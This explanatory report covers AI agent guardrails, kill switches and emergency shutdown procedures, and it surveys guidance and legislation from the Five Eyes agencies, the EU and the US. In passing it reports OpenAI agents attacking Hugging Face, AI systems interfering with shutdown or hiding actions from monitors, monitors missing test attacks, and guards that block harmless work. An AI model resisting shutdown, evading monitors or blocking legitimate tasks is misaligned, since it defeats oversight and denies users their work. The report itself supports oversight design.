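Other tests found similar results. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes software that checks where data came from before an action takes effect, and gives the agent corrective feedback if the action breaks a rule. Across four benchmarks, it cut the success rate of attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and agents completed up to 12.7% more tasks than without a defence. Mou (2026) reports in *ToolSafe* that a guard with feedback reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and that agents completed about 10% more harmless tasks when under attack. The designers tested their own systems, but feedback could plausibly improve results during an attack because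 it can return a misled agent to the user's task.

A false block does much less harm if the agent can correct the problem and try again. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two guards on agents facing manipulative conversations. One blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and the agent still reached the correct safe outcome in 91.7% of the conversations with a block. The other blocked 32.2% of calls. In 101 harmless conversations, it blocked an authorised action and never approved it later, and the agent failed the task in 100 of them.

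*AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned safeguards on a coding agent and found that they caused the loss of harmless work in 55 of 300 runs. The agent sometimes gave up work it could have continued safely. Check Point also warns that people may start to bypass safeguards that interrupt them too often.

Replanning after a block takes time, and the new plan may be no safer, as *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) notes for agents that control robots. A retry limit keeps the agent from replanning forever. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design that gives the agent feedback and a set number of retries. If the agent uses them all, the software permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history.

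There may also be no safe alternative. Every full task in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, can be completed safely, but a real outage may not have a safe solution. When an attacker has taken control of an agent, Check Point itself recommends an immediate automatic stop, because a person couldn't react quickly enough.

Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, steering doesn't detect a false outage report, because restarting the service still fits the agent's task. But the software could suggest restarting one server first, so that a false report interrupts fewer payments.

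## Emergency shutdown by people, and what official rules ask for

When milder measures can't contain an agent, a person may have to shut it down. This takes more than ending the agent's process. Suppose the payment agent starts blocking honest customers and sending money to the wrong accounts, and an engineer ends its process at 14:00. Much of what it set in motion can continue:

| What remains | What can still happen after 14:00 | How to stop it |
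|---|---|---|
| Credentials (the passwords and access keys that identify the agent) | Any program that holds one can send payments in the agent's name | Revoke them at every system that accepts them |
| Network access | A script that the agent started on another server keeps calling the payment service | Block that server's connections |
| Queued jobs | Another program carries out 40 account blocks that were waiting in a queue | Pause the queue |
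| Copies and helpers | The standby agent notices 30 seconds of silence and takes over, with the same model and the same false signal | Turn off the standby, automatic restarts and any agents this one created |
| Instructions already sent | The bank makes three transfers that the agent scheduled for 17:00 | Cancel them with the bank before then |

The order of the steps matters, because ending the process first would bring in the standby half a minute later. A safer order would be:

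1. Block new actions at the gateway that the agent's calls pass through.
2. Turn off the standby and automatic restarts.
3. Revoke the credentials and pause the queues.
4. End the process and its helpers, but keep their logs and notes.
5. Cancel any instructions that outside systems haven't carried out yet.
6. Put the payment service into a safe state and assign an engineer to run it.

The paused queue may also contain legitimate refunds, so someone has to sort through it. The software should recheck the facts behind each job before releasing it. To confirm that the shutdown worked, the engineer should check the bank's records and the customer database for new actions in the agent's name, because the agent's own report isn't good evidence.

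### How long a revoked key keeps working

Revoking a key doesn't always take effect immediately. To save time, many services check a key's signature and expiry date themselves, without asking the system that issued it. They may therefore rely on outdated permission and accept a revoked key until it expires.

If the payment service limits the agent to a burst of 10 actions plus 2 more per minute, a key that stays valid for T minutes after the shutdown allows up to

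10 + 2T further actions

That is 130 actions for a key with an hour left and 20 for one with five minutes left. Short-lived keys reduce the damage, but they make every agent depend on the service that issues them. If that service goes down, healthy agents lose access within minutes, perhaps halfway through a repair. Expired credentials caused similar trouble for Redshift during Amazon's outage.

### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

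The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance that the Australian agency published in May with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has no separate chapter on kill switches, but several of its recommendations determine whether a shutdown will work:

- Credentials should expire when a job is complete, and software should check permissions at every request. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the software checks only at startup.
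- Each agent should have its own identity in a trusted registry. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed.
- Delegated permissions should expire, because agents can create helpers that operators don't always see.
- People should be able to monitor a task and interrupt it while it is running.
- In uncertain situations, agents should by default stop and refer the matter to a person.

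Separate identities also make a shutdown more precise. If the payment agent shares a password with the program that issues refunds, revoking that password stops both.

The agencies don't explain how to handle queued jobs or instructions that an outside system has already accepted, so a company has to work that out itself. They do recommend testing incident response procedures. For the payment company, a useful test would measure the time from the decision to shut down to the agent's last effect on any outside system.

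The guidance is much more cautious than current practice. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and it lists system resets among the actions that may need a person's approval. An agent that sends money and restarts services by itself has far more autonomy than the guidance recommends.

The agencies aim their design advice mainly at developers, and their advice on deploying and operating agents at vendors and organisations that run agents. The payment company is one of these organisations, but it can't safely interrupt a task unless the developer built in a way to do so.

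On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, published further advice in a blog post. It urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, adds that organisations should be able to halt agents rapidly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is for organisations that build or operate agents, and that the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

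### The EU's stop button

All of that advice is voluntary. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, although its main duties don't apply yet. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

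The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The list would normally cover an agent that decides who gets credit, but probably not one that restarts a payment company's servers, even though that agent could do a lot of damage.

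### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring certain companies to be able to:

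- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down completely

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, if the developer also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would therefore mainly cover the largest AI developers. The payment company wouldn't be covered for using such a model in its own operations, but its agent would stop working if the developer had to shut the model down.

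The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Other kinds needn't cause any damage, such as an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

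The company would carry out the shutdown itself, and the department would get no access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The order would have to be proportionate. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version.

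The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack began in an internal test with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The damage spread outside the test, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. It would be better for the bill's text to settle this.

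On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lieu could reintroduce it under better conditions, because he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January and his party won majorities in both chambers.

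### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

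Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety. It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order itself doesn't require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

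California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Governor Newsom's order also calls for ways to extend that reporting to more cases where a company loses control of its AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations could lead to a special legislative session, but they can't bind any company until the legislature acts.

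| Measure | Latest status | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance and NCSC advice | Published, voluntary | Developers, vendors and organisations that run agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for their users |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | The largest AI developers |
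| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 | Companies that sell advanced models |
| California's executive order | Signed on 18 September 2026, with recommendations due on 16 November | State officials now, and frontier developers if the law changes |

The American proposals therefore mostly concern the companies that develop the models. A company that deploys an agent has far more control over the agent's passwords, queues and bank instructions than the model's developer does, but none of these proposals would require the deploying company to prepare to stop them.

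### Would a kill switch work in time?

Supporters want a guaranteed last resort. Kennedy argues that people must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable, and he rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks, because it would cause delay. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the House bill because it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the government act when a deployed system poses serious risks. The case for the company requirement seems stronger, because a company can test a shutdown procedure in advance, and without a legal duty it might discover during an emergency that the procedure doesn't work.

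One objection is that people react too slowly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent could take 70 actions in that time under the payment service's rate limit, and a single bank transfer takes only a second.

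Half an hour is enough if the warning comes early. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI overhauled the system after that attack, so the claim doesn't show how well it would detect a different one. The company also aims to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems, which suggests it doesn't expect people to always be fast enough.

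A government order under the House bill would be slower still. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident, although officials could learn of it sooner. The order might stop an AI system that keeps causing harm for weeks, but it can't replace rate limits and automatic halts.

A kill switch, however fast, also helps only if someone knows that something is wrong. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so these figures don't give the detection rate in ordinary use.

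### Stopping services that did nothing wrong

The other main objection is that a shutdown can disrupt services that aren't at fault. If 10,000 companies use a model and one company's agent goes wrong, shutting down the model also stops the other 9,999 from using it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the House bill raises concerns about business continuity. Paul made a broader complaint about Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

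This is a strong argument against a switch with only one setting, but a weaker one against the House bill, which includes suspending a single account. Some products can already stop agents selectively. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

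If the model itself is faulty, though, suspending one account leaves the same fault in every other agent that uses the model. The payment company should therefore prepare to lose access to its model without warning, for example by keeping a second model ready or training staff to run the service by hand.

### Models that run elsewhere

A developer can't shut down a model that other people run on their own machines. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that his bill as written wouldn't affect *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, according to his office. He called them a difficult problem because the developer can't fix a model once people have downloaded it.

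In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. In principle, withdrawing the authorisation would stop any model running on those chips. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they would need to be much harder to circumvent, and that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips included the technology. Until then, if the payment company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its engineers have to be able to shut the model down.
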